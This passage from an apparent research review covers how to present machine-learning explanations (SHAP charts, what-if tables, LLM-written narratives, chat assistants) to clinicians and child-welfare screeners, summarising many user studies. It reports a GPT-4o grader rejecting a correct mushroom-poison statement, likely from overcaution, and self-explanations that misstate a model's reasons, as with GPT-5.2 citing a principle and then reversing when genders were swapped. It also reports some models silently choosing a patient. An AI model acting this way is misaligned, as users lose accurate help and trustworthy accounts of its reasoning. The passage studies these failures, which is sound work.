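In the Colorado tool, a red bar pointing right means that a factor raised the child's score, and a blue bar pointing left means that it lowered the score. Arrows pointing up or down repeat this information, which helps people who cannot rely on colour. Some charts in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) used red and green, which people with the most common forms of colour-blindness confuse. Four of the study's participants reported colour-blindness.

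Software packages differ in how their charts show that a factor raised the prediction. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) tested charts from several packages in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* In the two SHAP charts, such a factor had a red bar, which pointed right in one of them. In the chart from LIME, another method, it had an orange bar pointing left. An expert who uses both methods could easily read one of the charts backwards.

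Domain experts can also misread labels that come from data science, so Zytek and colleagues wrote "risk" and "protective" instead of "positive" and "negative". *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* uses "parameter importance" instead of "feature importance", so that clinicians do not need to know what a feature is.

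*Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a review of healthcare professionals' views, found that they preferred whole-number percentages. Decimals, negative values and figures that did not add up to 100 per cent confused them. SHAP produces all three. Designers can round the decimals and use a bar's direction in place of the minus sign, but they still have to explain on the chart that the contributions add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction, not to 100 per cent.

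Zytek and colleagues warn that the order of the bars might affect decisions through availability bias, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes to mind most easily, though they did not test this. Screeners could sort the Colorado list from the lowest contribution to the highest, which put protective factors first, or from the highest to the lowest. *Improving Explanations* (2026) describes written explanations that give the prediction, then the features that support it, and then those that count against it. If Zytek and colleagues are right, this order favours agreement with the model, because the reader always sees the supporting features first.

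Showing risk and protective factors side by side, as the screeners asked, avoids putting either group on top. But two lists of equal length can look balanced even if, for example, five risk factors add 12 points and five protective factors remove only 3. Some screeners did seem to judge by the number of factors, since they gave "very few risk factors" and "the lack of protective factors" as reasons for trusting the model. Drawing both lists to the same scale and printing a total under each would make the difference clear.

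The final Colorado tool shows ten factors unless the screener asks for more, so the visible bars don't add up to the whole difference from the average. A last line such as "all other factors: +2" would account for the rest. Correlated features are harder to deal with because, as *FINCH* (2025) points out, SHAP may assign their combined influence to one of them or split it between them. A short bar therefore doesn't always mean that a factor is unimportant.

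### Average patients, normal ranges and trends

Every feature's contribution is measured against a baseline, and experts may have a different baseline in mind. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist about a prototype that uses seven blood values to warn of decompensation, a sudden worsening of heart failure. Each participant saw the same patient's risk explained with SHAP bars, a what-if table and a simple rule.

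Twelve of the 15 ranked the bars first. They liked being able to see quickly which values mattered, and ten said the explanation matched their clinical experience. Several did not understand the axis labels or units at first, and one said they did not know what a SHAP value was, but a brief explanation was enough.

Participants also asked for normal ranges, which is sensible, but a normal range describes healthy people, while a SHAP bar compares the patient with the average case in the data. Of the 173 sets of blood results behind this model, 95 came from patients with decompensation, so the average case was quite ill. A blood value could be well above the normal range and still lower the predicted risk because it was better than average for this group. A cardiologist who saw an abnormal value next to a bar for lower risk might think the model had made a mistake, as happens with the screener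 who sees three past referrals counted as protective.

The chart could show both the normal range and the average in the data. With invented numbers, a line might read "Creatinine 130 (normal: up to 105; average in the data: 160)". The normal range helps the doctor judge the patient, and the average explains the direction of the bar. *Improving Explanations* gives the average beside each numerical value, but not the normal range.

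Some participants wanted to see changes over time. One cardiologist said that a risk of 83 per cent meant little alone, but that a tenfold increase would be a reason to call the patient immediately. The ventilation project designed a table for this purpose, in which each column is an earlier recommendation and the shade of each cell shows how important a parameter was at the time. The developers of the heart failure prototype trained its model on single blood tests, so it does not take trends into account. A line showing a steep rise would help the cardiologist, but it should have a note saying that the model did not use the trend.

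### What does the length of a bar mean?

The QCancer tool estimates a patient's risk of cancer from age, symptoms and other risk factors. Rago and colleagues used it to test whether people's reactions to an explanation depend on its content (how the software calculates each factor's contribution) or its format (chart or text).

They compared SHAP with a simpler method called Occlusion-1. It changes one feature to a reference value, leaves the others as they are, and records how much the prediction changes:

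$$\text{contribution of } i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with feature } i \text{ at its reference value})$$

The two methods give different answers whenever features interact. In the earlier invented SHAP example, the average prediction was 6, and the prediction was 10 with age alone, 8 with past referrals alone, and 14 with both.

| Method | Age | Past referrals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5 | 3 | 8 |
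| Occlusion-1 | 14 − 8 = 6 | 14 − 10 = 4 | 10 |

The prediction is only 8 points above the average. Occlusion-1 gives a total of 10 because it counts the 2 extra points from the combination twice, once for each feature.

The excess can be much larger. One fictitious patient in the study was a 65-year-old woman who smoked heavily and had difficulty swallowing, indigestion and a poor appetite. QCancer put her risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer at 31.9 per cent. The reference was a healthy 40-year-old woman who did not smoke. Occlusion-1 attributed 30.8 percentage points to difficulty swallowing, 28.7 to age and 22.1 to indigestion. The six contributions displayed added up to about 108 points, more than three times the risk they were supposed to explain. Each figure is correct because it describes a different imaginary patient, but a reader who adds them up will be confused.

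The text version's statement that difficulty swallowing "increased this risk by 30.793%" was also ambiguous. Readers could take it as a relative increase from about 24% (24.4 × 1.308 = 31.9), but by the method's definition, the risk without difficulty swallowing would have been about 1%. "Without difficulty swallowing, the predicted risk would be 1%, not 32%" is clearer and doesn't need three decimal places.

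The researchers ran the experiment with 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Each participant saw the SHAP chart for two patients and Occlusion-1, as either a chart or text, for two others. They rated their understanding of each explanation from 0 to 10.

| Explanation | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | 5.62 | 6.18 |
| Occlusion-1 chart | 5.49 | 6.81 |
| Occlusion-1 text | 6.55 | 6.73 |

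Only the text scored significantly higher than the SHAP chart in both groups. For the public, the simpler method helped only when it was presented as text, so format seems to have mattered more than content. The students rated the two forms of Occlusion-1 about equally. Compared with the SHAP chart, the public trusted the text more, while the students trusted the Occlusion-1 chart more. The experiment cannot completely separate content from format because it had no text version of SHAP. Rago and colleagues thought that any wording simple enough to read would misrepresent SHAP.

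The researchers also tested whether participants understood a feature's percentage by asking them to choose its correct meaning from four descriptions, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. Converted from the odds in the study, the estimated success rates for SHAP were about 32 per cent for the public and 24 per cent for the students, and for Occlusion-1 about 24 and 39 per cent. Only the students' result for Occlusion-1 was reliably better than guessing. Yet 72 per cent of the public and 86 per cent of the students correctly named the most important feature for at least three of the four patients.

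The definitions were abstract, and Rago and colleagues accept that the test may have been too difficult. Still, the two results together suggest that people can tell from these explanations which factor matters most without knowing what the percentages mean. That may be enough for a screener deciding where to look in a family's history, but it isn't enough for a doctor who wants to know how much the risk would fall if a symptom turned out to be a recording error.

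Professionals also disagree about whether charts or text explain a prediction better. A cardiologist told Haas and colleagues that "in everyday practice, visualization beats text". But in *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require from explanations under European data protection law, some participants found the SHAP plot confusing, and one usually understood written text better. Cardiologists read charts every day, which probably explains some of the difference.

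### Adding a clinical explanation

A designer can combine the two formats. Hur and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* with 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. The clinicians worked through short written cases, six for each kind of display. In each case, they made a decision, saw the AI system's advice, and then decided again. The advice was either the result alone, the result with a SHAP chart, or the result with both the chart and a clinical explanation. The researchers counterbalanced the displays, varying their order between participants so that practice or tiredness would not favour one display.

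The main measure was weight of advice, the share of the distance from a person's first answer to the advice that the person then moves:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

Suppose a surgeon first plans to order 2 units of blood, the system advises 6, and the surgeon settles on 5. The weight of advice is (5 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 0.75. A value of 0 means the surgeon ignored the advice, and 1 means the surgeon adopted it completely.

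| Average score | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Trust | 25.8 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Usability, out of 100 | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

Every score rose with each addition to the display. The satisfaction scores are the least informative, since people who saw only a result had no explanation to rate. The usability questionnaire is more useful because it included questions about complexity. Clinicians did not find the fuller displays more complex or cumbersome than the result alone, although they had more to read.

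The effect varied between groups of clinicians. Senior doctors on the hospital faculty were the most sceptical at first, and their weight of advice rose from 0.34 with the result only to 0.73 with both additions. Among clinicians in surgical departments, it rose from 0.48 to 0.58, which could be due to chance. The groups were small, but the surgical result is worth following up because surgeons are among the people most likely to use such a tool.

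The study had no group that saw the clinical explanation without the SHAP chart, so it is unclear whether the chart was unnecessary once the explanation was there or the two worked better together.

More importantly, the weight of advice measures how much clinicians accept advice, regardless of whether it is correct. In the example, the surgeon's change from 2 to 5 units reduced the error from four units to one if the patient needed 6, but increased it from one to two if the patient needed 3. The weight of advice is 0.75 in both cases. A good display would produce a high weight when the advice is right and a low one when it is wrong, but an average over all cases cannot show whether this happened. Hur and colleagues found that clinicians accepted more advice when they saw a clinical explanation, but whether this would have helped patients depends on how good the advice was.

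### What-if displays

A what-if display shows what the model would predict for different inputs. In the Colorado sandbox, screeners could change up to four factors and see the new score. A second table listed the score that would result from reversing each yes/no factor on its own. Other tools draw a line for each feature showing how the prediction changes as that feature rises or falls. A counterfactual explanation shows the smallest changes to the inputs that would produce a desired prediction.

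The screeners thought the sandbox repeated much of the contributions page. The two are related but give different numbers. Suppose a factor adds 4 points to the model's weighted sum and a quarter of referred children have it. A child with the factor gets a contribution of 4 × (1 − 0.25) = 3, because SHAP compares the child with the average. Reversing the factor in the sandbox removes the full 4 points. A screener who noticed both numbers could reasonably ask which was right. Both are, because the contribution measures the difference from the average and the sandbox measures the effect of changing the factor for that child.

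People can also mistake the model's response for a forecast of what would happen in the world. Zytek and colleagues found that what-if displays made participants more likely to read causes into the explanation. In the cardiology interviews, the what-if table listed three imaginary versions of the patient with different blood values. One cardiologist said it showed which treatments to pursue, but another worried that it might lead someone to wrongly give a transfusion to raise the patient's haemoglobin.

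For example, entering a lower value for NT-proBNP, a substance in the blood that rises when the heart is under strain, lowered the predicted risk in the table but would not make the patient healthier. NT-proBNP is a sign of heart failure, and the internist pointed out that doctors cannot influence it directly.

Another difficulty is that features often change together. A drug that removes excess fluid can also alter a patient's potassium and creatinine, but a what-if tool may change one value and hold the rest fixed. It then makes a prediction for a patient who could not exist, or who is at least unlike anyone in the training data, so the model has little relevant data to draw on. One cardiologist objected to a sodium level of 155 for this reason, calling it "incompatible with life". The Colorado sandbox had the same fault because it let users record a child as both ten years old and under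 one.

Six of the 15 participants misread the table's three rows as one patient's results over time. This mistake could be dangerous, because a patient who seems to be improving might get less attention. Labelling each row "imaginary patient" would probably help.

Designers can prevent some of these errors by making linked features change together, rejecting impossible values, and marking the features that nobody can alter. A title such as "How the model would respond" is also safer than "How to reduce the risk". These changes make the display represent the model more accurately, but developers would still need evidence about causes, such as results from a treatment trial, to learn what would reduce the risk.

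Despite these problems, nine of the 15 participants found the level of actionability good, and several suggested using the tables for training. A learner with enough time can learn how the model behaves from a few worked examples, without having to base a patient's treatment on them.

### Similar past cases

A similar-case display shows real people and what happened to them, which seems to make it easier to understand. The screeners rejected theirs for professional reasons, but such displays also have statistical weaknesses that would matter in any field.

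Showing similar cases requires a definition of similarity. The Colorado mock-up gave equal weight to each of the model's more than 400 factors, many of which had little or no effect on the score. It could therefore present two children as very similar because they matched on hundreds of irrelevant factors, even if they differed on the one that mattered most, such as an earlier removal from home. Weighting the factors by their importance to the model would help, but the similar cases would then no longer be independent evidence, because the search would ignore any important factor that the model ignored.

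A few cases are also a poor guide to risk. At a score of 15, about 14 in 100 children in Larimer County are later removed from home. If the display showed five children who each had that risk, there would be a 47 per cent chance (0.86⁵) that none was removed, and about one display in seven would include two or more removals. Two screening teams could therefore see very different histories for children with the same risk, and a vivid story of a removal would be hard to forget. Showing the removal rate for a much larger group beside the five stories would give the team something to check them against.

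The danger the screeners saw, which Zytek and colleagues call representativeness bias, also applies to later reviews. County officials said reviewers had used similar cases to justify unusual predictions, and someone who looks for a past case that supports the model will probably find one.

### Decision trees, networks and rules

Some explanations describe the steps to a prediction instead of listing contributions. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) tested three kinds of explanation on ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, five in infectious diseases and five in emergency medicine. The models predicted whether a patient with COVID-19 needed a hospital bed or could go home.

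Each clinician reviewed ten real cases with three explanations. One was a SHAP chart. Another was a decision tree, a series of questions about the patient that leads to a prediction. Software called AraucanaXAI built a tree around each case. The third was a Bayesian network, a separate model that represents the links between variables as probabilities. The clinicians rated how understandable the explanations were and how useful they were for making a decision, and named the most suitable one.

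SHAP received the highest ratings on both questions and was the favourite in 58 per cent of reviews. The infectious disease specialists chose it in 72 per cent of their reviews, while the emergency doctors chose it in 44 per cent and the tree in 36 per cent. One emergency doctor said the tree resembled the flowcharts that doctors in that specialty have in mind. Two clinicians who thought aloud as they worked spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and more than 30 on each tree.

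The researchers had chosen cases so that half of the predictions were wrong. The clinicians knew that some were wrong, but they still agreed with 86 per cent of the predictions on average. Even if they agreed with every correct prediction, they must also have accepted 72 per cent of the wrong ones.

This looks like serious over-reliance, but a few details make it less clear. A prediction counted as "wrong" if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, and many of these cases were probably borderline. The clinicians also saw the correct predictions first, which may have built their trust. They gave one answer after seeing all three explanations, so the study cannot show whether SHAP, the tree or the network influenced them, or whether they would have agreed just as often without any explanation. The clinicians preferred SHAP, but there was no sign that they could use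 it to spot mistakes.

A simple rule is quicker to read than a tree. The rule in the cardiology study used only two blood values to explain why a patient was at high risk. Ten of the 15 participants criticised its lack of relevance, often because they already knew what it showed, though two ranked it first. One cardiologist thought it would suit a discharge letter to a general practitioner, so a rule that is too obvious for a specialist may still be useful to a doctor in another field.

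Eight participants wanted a combination, typically the bar chart first, with the what-if table one click away. This is a reasonable starting point for a design, but the Colorado screeners and the turbine analysts also had extra pages and rarely needed some of them.

### When people trust what they do not understand

Kaufman and colleagues measured how well people understood six displays and how much they trusted the model behind them. The 438 participants, most with little or no knowledge of machine learning, each saw loan recommendations in only one kind of display. The model was biased and more likely to recommend a loan for a man than for a woman. The questions tested whether participants could tell what the model had recommended, which feature mattered most, and which features had counted for or against a loan.

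| Display | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME bar chart | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP bars, one below another | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP bars, joined in a single strip | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| Table of contributions | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| What-if profile for each feature | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Simple rules | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The displays that stated each feature's contribution were much easier to understand than the what-if profiles and rules, which left people to work that out themselves. But participants trusted the model most when they saw the what-if profiles, one of the two displays they understood least. People who understood more tended to notice more bias, and those who noticed more bias trusted the model less. When the researchers controlled for perceived bias, understanding had no significant effect on trust.

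The lower trust was a good result because the model treated women unfairly. A designer who judged these displays by trust alone would have chosen one that hid the problem. Asking people how well they understood would not have helped much either, since their ratings correlated only weakly with their test scores (0.33, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

In follow-up experiments, the researchers changed one thing at a time. Making the model fairer increased trust by 0.44 standard deviations. Keeping the same model but redesigning the display so that people noticed less bias also increased trust, by 0.19 standard deviations. So if trust rises after a redesign, designers should check whether they improved people's understanding or just made a fault harder to see.

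These participants were not loan officers, who might have noticed the bias whichever display they saw. Professionals do not always respond to explanations. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, adding an explanation to a recommendation did not significantly change healthcare workers' trust, satisfaction or sense of understanding.

How well people perform with a display can differ from how much they trust it or understand it. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports on a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, in which clinicians did best when they saw only the model's prediction, with no explanation. The study used diagnosis from images and included explanations written by language models, so the result may not apply to a bar chart of risk factors. Designers still have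 a reason to include the prediction alone in any comparison of charts, and to score users' decisions as well as collect their ratings.

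## Can a language model write the explanation?

Hur and colleagues found that clinicians accepted more advice when a clinical explanation accompanied the SHAP chart. Each case needs its own explanation, which a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can write in seconds.

A language model can do two jobs in explaining a prediction. In the first, a separate model makes the prediction, SHAP computes how much each feature contributed, and the language model only puts those contributions into sentences. Anyone who has the numbers can check the sentences against them. In the second, the language model makes the prediction and then explains its own answer. There is no list of contributions to check that explanation against, so people can test it only indirectly. The two kinds of explanation look alike on the screen, since both are a paragraph of confident prose.

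### How Explingo turns contributions into sentences

*Explingo* (2024) describes a system for the first job, and Zytek covers it in detail in her thesis. Its Narrator writes a short narrative version of a SHAP explanation, and its Grader scores that narrative. Both use the language model GPT-4o, and the process has five steps.

1. Software computes the contributions and keeps the largest ones, whether they raise or lower the prediction.
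2. It lists each feature's name, value and contribution.
3. The Narrator receives this list, a note on how to read it, a sentence about what the model predicts, and a few example narratives in the style that the users want.
4. The Grader receives the finished narrative and the same list, and gives the narrative a score.
5. If the score is too low, the interface can show the ordinary chart instead.

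In the invented SHAP example, a child's age added 5 points to the prediction and past referrals added 3. Suppose the child is under one and has four past referrals. The list would be "(age, under 1, +5), (past referrals, 4, +3)", and a good narrative would read, "The child is under one, which raises the score by 5 points. Four past referrals raise it by another 3."

The Grader uses four measures.

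| Measure | What it checks | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Everything in the narrative agrees with the list | 0 or 1 |
| Completeness | Every feature appears, with its value and direction | 0 to 2 |
| Fluency | The style matches the example narratives | 0 to 4 |
| Conciseness | The narrative is short for the number of features | 0 to 4 |

GPT-4o judges the first three, and ordinary software calculates conciseness from the word count. If developers allow ten words per feature, the 20-word narrative above gets 4, a 30-word version would get 2, and a 40-word version would get 0. Zytek multiplied accuracy by 4 and completeness by 2, so each measure contributed up to 4 of the 16 possible points.

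### Which errors does the Grader catch?

The table shows three faulty narratives for the same child.

| Narrative | Fault | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| "Being under one raises the score by 5 points, but four past referrals lower it by 3." | Wrong direction | Accuracy 0 |
| "Four past referrals raise the score by 3 points." | Age is missing | Accuracy 1, completeness 0 |
| "Being under one adds 5 points. Four past referrals add 3, because earlier help did not work." | Invented reason | Unknown |

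The first error is the most dangerous, because a screener would think the family's history had lowered the predicted risk. An early version of the Grader regularly missed errors in direction when the numbers were right. Zytek then instructed it to check the direction and to go through the features one at a time.

She then compared the Grader's scores with human labels on 50 narratives for accuracy and 50 for completeness, and the two matched on 96 per cent of each set. But she had revised the instructions until they worked well on these same narratives, so agreement on new ones could be lower. Only 16 of the narratives were inaccurate, and the Grader passed one of them. With so few inaccurate narratives, the true rate of missed errors could be anywhere from close to zero to 30 per cent. All 16 had a wrong value or a wrong direction, so the comparison did not test whether the Grader would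 catch an invented reason.

Zytek tested the Narrator on 169 explanations of predictions about house prices, poisonous mushrooms, malware in PDF files and students' results. The table gives average scores out of 4 for three of the settings.

| Examples given to the Narrator | Accuracy | Completeness | Fluency | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.47 | 0.85 |
| Five written by hand | 3.11 | 3.29 | 3.64 | 3.67 |
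| One written by hand, three generated | 3.80 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.73 |

The last setting had the highest total, 15.03 out of 16. Without examples the narratives were accurate but long-winded, with phrases like "increasing the price by 16382.07 units". The ranking depends on the weight given to each criterion. An accuracy score of 3.80 implies that one narrative in 20 is wrong, and a child welfare agency might well prefer clumsy but accurate sentences to smooth ones with that error rate. In Zytek's breakdown by dataset, accuracy averages only 3.2.

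Some of the low scores seem to be grading errors. One set of malware narratives got 0 for accuracy, possibly because they used comparisons such as "the larger file size" and the Grader had no information about typical sizes. The Grader also rejected a correct narrative in which a mushroom's lack of smell made it more likely to be poisonous. Zytek speculates that safety training had made GPT-4o overcautious about poison. A Grader that rejects accurate but surprising statements would be a problem in child welfare, where screeners needed to see that missing birth dates had lowered a child's score, even though this looked like a mistake.

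A fixed template such as "Age: under 1. Raises the score by 5 points" would make none of these errors. The argument for using a language model is that people find its prose easier to take in. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Martens and colleagues in which members of the public found narratives more convincing than the SHAP output alone in 93 per cent of cases. They also tended to understand the model's reasoning much better, but they agreed with its predictions just as often. Zytek has not yet tested whether Explingo's narratives help people make better decisions.

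Writing and grading a narrative costs about 0.4 US cents, so cost is no obstacle. Confidentiality could be one, since an agency that uses GPT-4o has to send details of each case to an outside company. Zytek also tried a much smaller model that an agency could run on its own computers. It matched the style of the examples well, but was less accurate and less complete.

She would like future narratives to explain why a feature matters. A house might sell for more because it was built in 1930, and the narrative could add that older houses in the area have better building materials. An estate agent might find this useful, but the SHAP list contains nothing about building materials. A language model that adds such a reason is no longer just rewording the explanation, and the Grader has no number to check the reason against.

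### When a language model explains its own answer

The same difficulty affects the whole explanation when the language model also made the prediction. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that these self-explanations are unlikely to come from introspection, and that existing fidelity tests don't suit them. One reason the tests are unsuitable is that a trivial change to the input, such as removing a comma, can change a language model's answer, so a changed answer doesn't prove that the explanation was false.

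Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, propose a test based on real cases that differ in one or two features. Suppose a language model says that one patient has heart disease and that another, who differs only in age, does not. A faithful explanation of the first answer should have mentioned age. The researchers gave a second language model the first patient's details and answer, and asked it to predict the answer for the other patient. It did this once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

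$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 80 to 85 per cent, the gain is 0.05 / 0.20, or 25 per cent.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. Self-explanations also helped more than explanations other models wrote for the same answers, which suggests they contain some information about how the model decides. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that people, too, predicted a model's answers better and more confidently when they had its explanations.

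But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that all five models making predictions got the second case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a vehicle drive on into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

These figures are averages, and a doctor with one patient cannot tell whether the explanation she is reading is misleading. She could change the patient's age and ask again, but that takes time and tests only one feature. A reworded SHAP explanation is easier to check because she can compare the text with the chart.

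### Step-by-step explanations for radiologists

A self-explanation may be useful as an argument even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer, because a radiologist can compare its claims with the scan. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience.

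Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, typing the diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. The researchers randomly assigned 24 radiologists to work without AI and gave the rest one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, without correcting any errors in it.

| Advice | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy, in percentage points (95% interval) |
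|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 24 | 75% | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 30 | 65% (first choice), 80% (any of the five) | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

Only the step-by-step group did clearly better than the radiologists without AI. It was 7.2 points more accurate than the group given the brief answer and 9.7 points more accurate than the group given five diagnoses. The poor result for the list is surprising, because doctors routinely consider several possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that radiologists stop looking for other diagnoses because a list of five looks complete.

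They conclude that the step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists notice GPT-4's mistakes. Their data show this benefit over the list, but not over the brief answer. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 80.0 per cent of the time with the list, 30.4 per cent with the reasoning and 30.6 per cent with the brief answer. When the diagnosis was right but the step-by-step reasoning contained an error, they followed the diagnosis 94.0 per cent of the time, so they do not seem to have checked the reasoning closely.

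Step-by-step advice had an advantage over the brief answer partly because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this. But among patients for whom all three kinds of advice were equally right or equally wrong, the step-by-step format had no significant effect. That comparison leaves out the patients for whom the AI made the most difference, so it doesn't settle whether the format itself helps.

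An early 2024 version of GPT-4, far weaker than current models, also did better on its own than every group of radiologists. The result also conflicts with the *Nature Medicine* study, in which clinicians did best with the prediction alone.

### Does fluent text persuade people when it is wrong?

Marusich and colleagues measured the effect of explanations separately for right and wrong predictions. They recruited 320 members of the public to judge whether a student would pass a course or whether a person's income was above a certain level. GPT-4o made a prediction for each case and was right roughly 67 to 76 per cent of the time. Some participants saw only the prediction. Others also saw GPT-4o's explanation of it, written in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

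None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy. People followed the prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and the mildly persuasive version had a similar but less certain effect. In a further analysis, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, so the explanations made people more compliant but no better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. The extremely persuasive text had less effect on reliance, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. People took longer to decide once the whole text was on the screen, though they may have spent some of that time reading.

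The neutral explanation increased reliance most, so an agency can't solve the problem just by asking for a measured tone. However, the participants had no special knowledge of students or incomes, whereas a radiologist or social worker has more expertise to check a plausible explanation against.

### Asking the system questions

Unlike a narrative, a chat assistant can answer follow-up questions. In a conversational explanation, the expert asks the assistant in ordinary language why a score is high or what would change it. This should help people who don't know which chart holds the answer they want.

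The largest of the recent experiments gives little support to this hope. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people without special training decided whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. They made a first decision, saw advice from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time, and decided again. One group received only the advice. The others could also consult SHAP charts, what-if tools and other explanations, through a dashboard or one of three chat assistants. Two assistants used buttons and menus, and one of these also referred to the reasons participants had given for their first decision. The third used GPT-4 and accepted any question.

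| Interface | Average time (minutes) | Final accuracy | Agreed with the AI | Kept their own right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 22 | 62% | 74% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 34 | 65% | 86% | 29% |
| Chat with buttons | 52 | 67% | 89% | 23% |
| Chat with buttons, using participants' reasons | 45 | 64% | 85% | 26% |
| Chat with GPT-4 | 62 | 63% | 89% | 11% |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. But every kind of explanation made people much more likely to switch from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, and the GPT-4 assistant was significantly worse for this than the dashboard. Using the assistant also took almost three times as long as using the advice alone, about four extra minutes per applicant. That would take up most of the time a screening team has for a case.

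In their summary, He and colleagues say that the chat interface improved understanding, but they found no significant difference between the dashboard and the two button-based assistants in their tests. On their objective measure, the GPT-4 group did worse than every other group that received explanations. This measure compares the three features a participant considered most important with SHAP's ranking, so people who understood the model but disagreed with it also score lower.

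Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, gave 42 people with some professional decision-making experience a deliberately flawed model of demand for rental bicycles. Everyone saw the same charts. While learning how the model worked, half could question a chat assistant and half had a fixed page of questions and answers. Both groups then made better predictions than the model, with an average error of 99 bicycles against its 121. But the two groups did not differ in accuracy, in understanding of the model or in finding its errors. Participants made only modest use of either kind of help, and the sample was small, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

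Some other studies are more positive. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) reports that talking to an assistant helped non-experts understand, accept and trust explanations. *Visual-Conversational Interface for Evidence-Based Explanation of Diabetes Risk Prediction* (Samimi, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that combines charts, a chat assistant and findings from medical research. The 30 healthcare professionals who tried it mostly asked about the model's explanations, and the researchers found that the conversations helped the professionals understand its assessments. No group used the charts without the chat, so the study can't show how much the conversation added.

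### Keeping the language model away from the numbers

*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) compares a chat assistant with a dashboard, using the same heart disease model and the same explanations in both. As an unusual safeguard, the assistant's language model never receives the results of the calculations it requests. It reads the user's question and chooses which calculation to run, for example the SHAP contributions for patient 42. Separate software then runs the calculation and prints the result in a fixed template. The language model therefore cannot misreport a contribution, and the patient's records stay within the hospital's own system.

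Only five people with healthcare backgrounds completed the study properly, so its results are anecdotal, but some are instructive. When asked which feature had contributed most to one patient's prediction, four of the five answered correctly with the chat. With the dashboard, all five instead named the feature that mattered most across all patients, because the global and local charts were next to each other. Most participants found the chat easier to use, but they typically trusted the two equally. The three who gave interviews all wanted the two combined.

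When asked what kind of model had made the predictions, one participant named Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the language model running the chat. The predictions came from a simple decision tree. Someone who confuses the two may trust a prediction because the chat is well written, or distrust it because chatbots make things up.

The safeguard also doesn't prevent the language model from choosing the wrong calculation. Barbu and colleagues tested six language models on 343 requests, and the models chose the right calculation with the right details 72 to 90 per cent of the time. When a user did not specify a patient, some models picked patient 0 or patient 1 without notifying the user. The clinician would then receive an accurate explanation of the wrong patient's risk. A chat assistant for experts should therefore print the patient's name above every answer, along with the name of the model that made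 the prediction.

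## How much information can an expert use during a decision?

A screening team cannot spare four extra minutes per case for a chat assistant. Its members can also run out of attention before they run out of time, and some displays take more attention to read than others that show the same information.

### Effort from the task and effort from the display

Cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller developed in the 1980s to improve teaching materials, distinguishes two sources of mental effort. Intrinsic load comes from the task itself. Judging whether a bruise fits a child's story about falling off a bicycle is hard however the information is displayed. Extraneous load comes from the way information is presented. The screeners who had to decode "role of child is sibling is FALSE" learned nothing more about the child from the extra effort.

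How much information an interface should show depends on what the designer wants the expert to do. If a screener only needs the score, a list of reasons for it is extra reading. If she is supposed to check the score, reading the reasons is part of her task, and removing them leaves her with less to read but also keeps her from doing part of the check.

*Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came close to isolating the effect of the display. In the study, 22 general practitioners each diagnosed 40 simulated patients, all with lung disease that was hard to identify. An AI system suggested a diagnosis and explained it in one of four formats, which arranged the information differently without adding diagnostic evidence.
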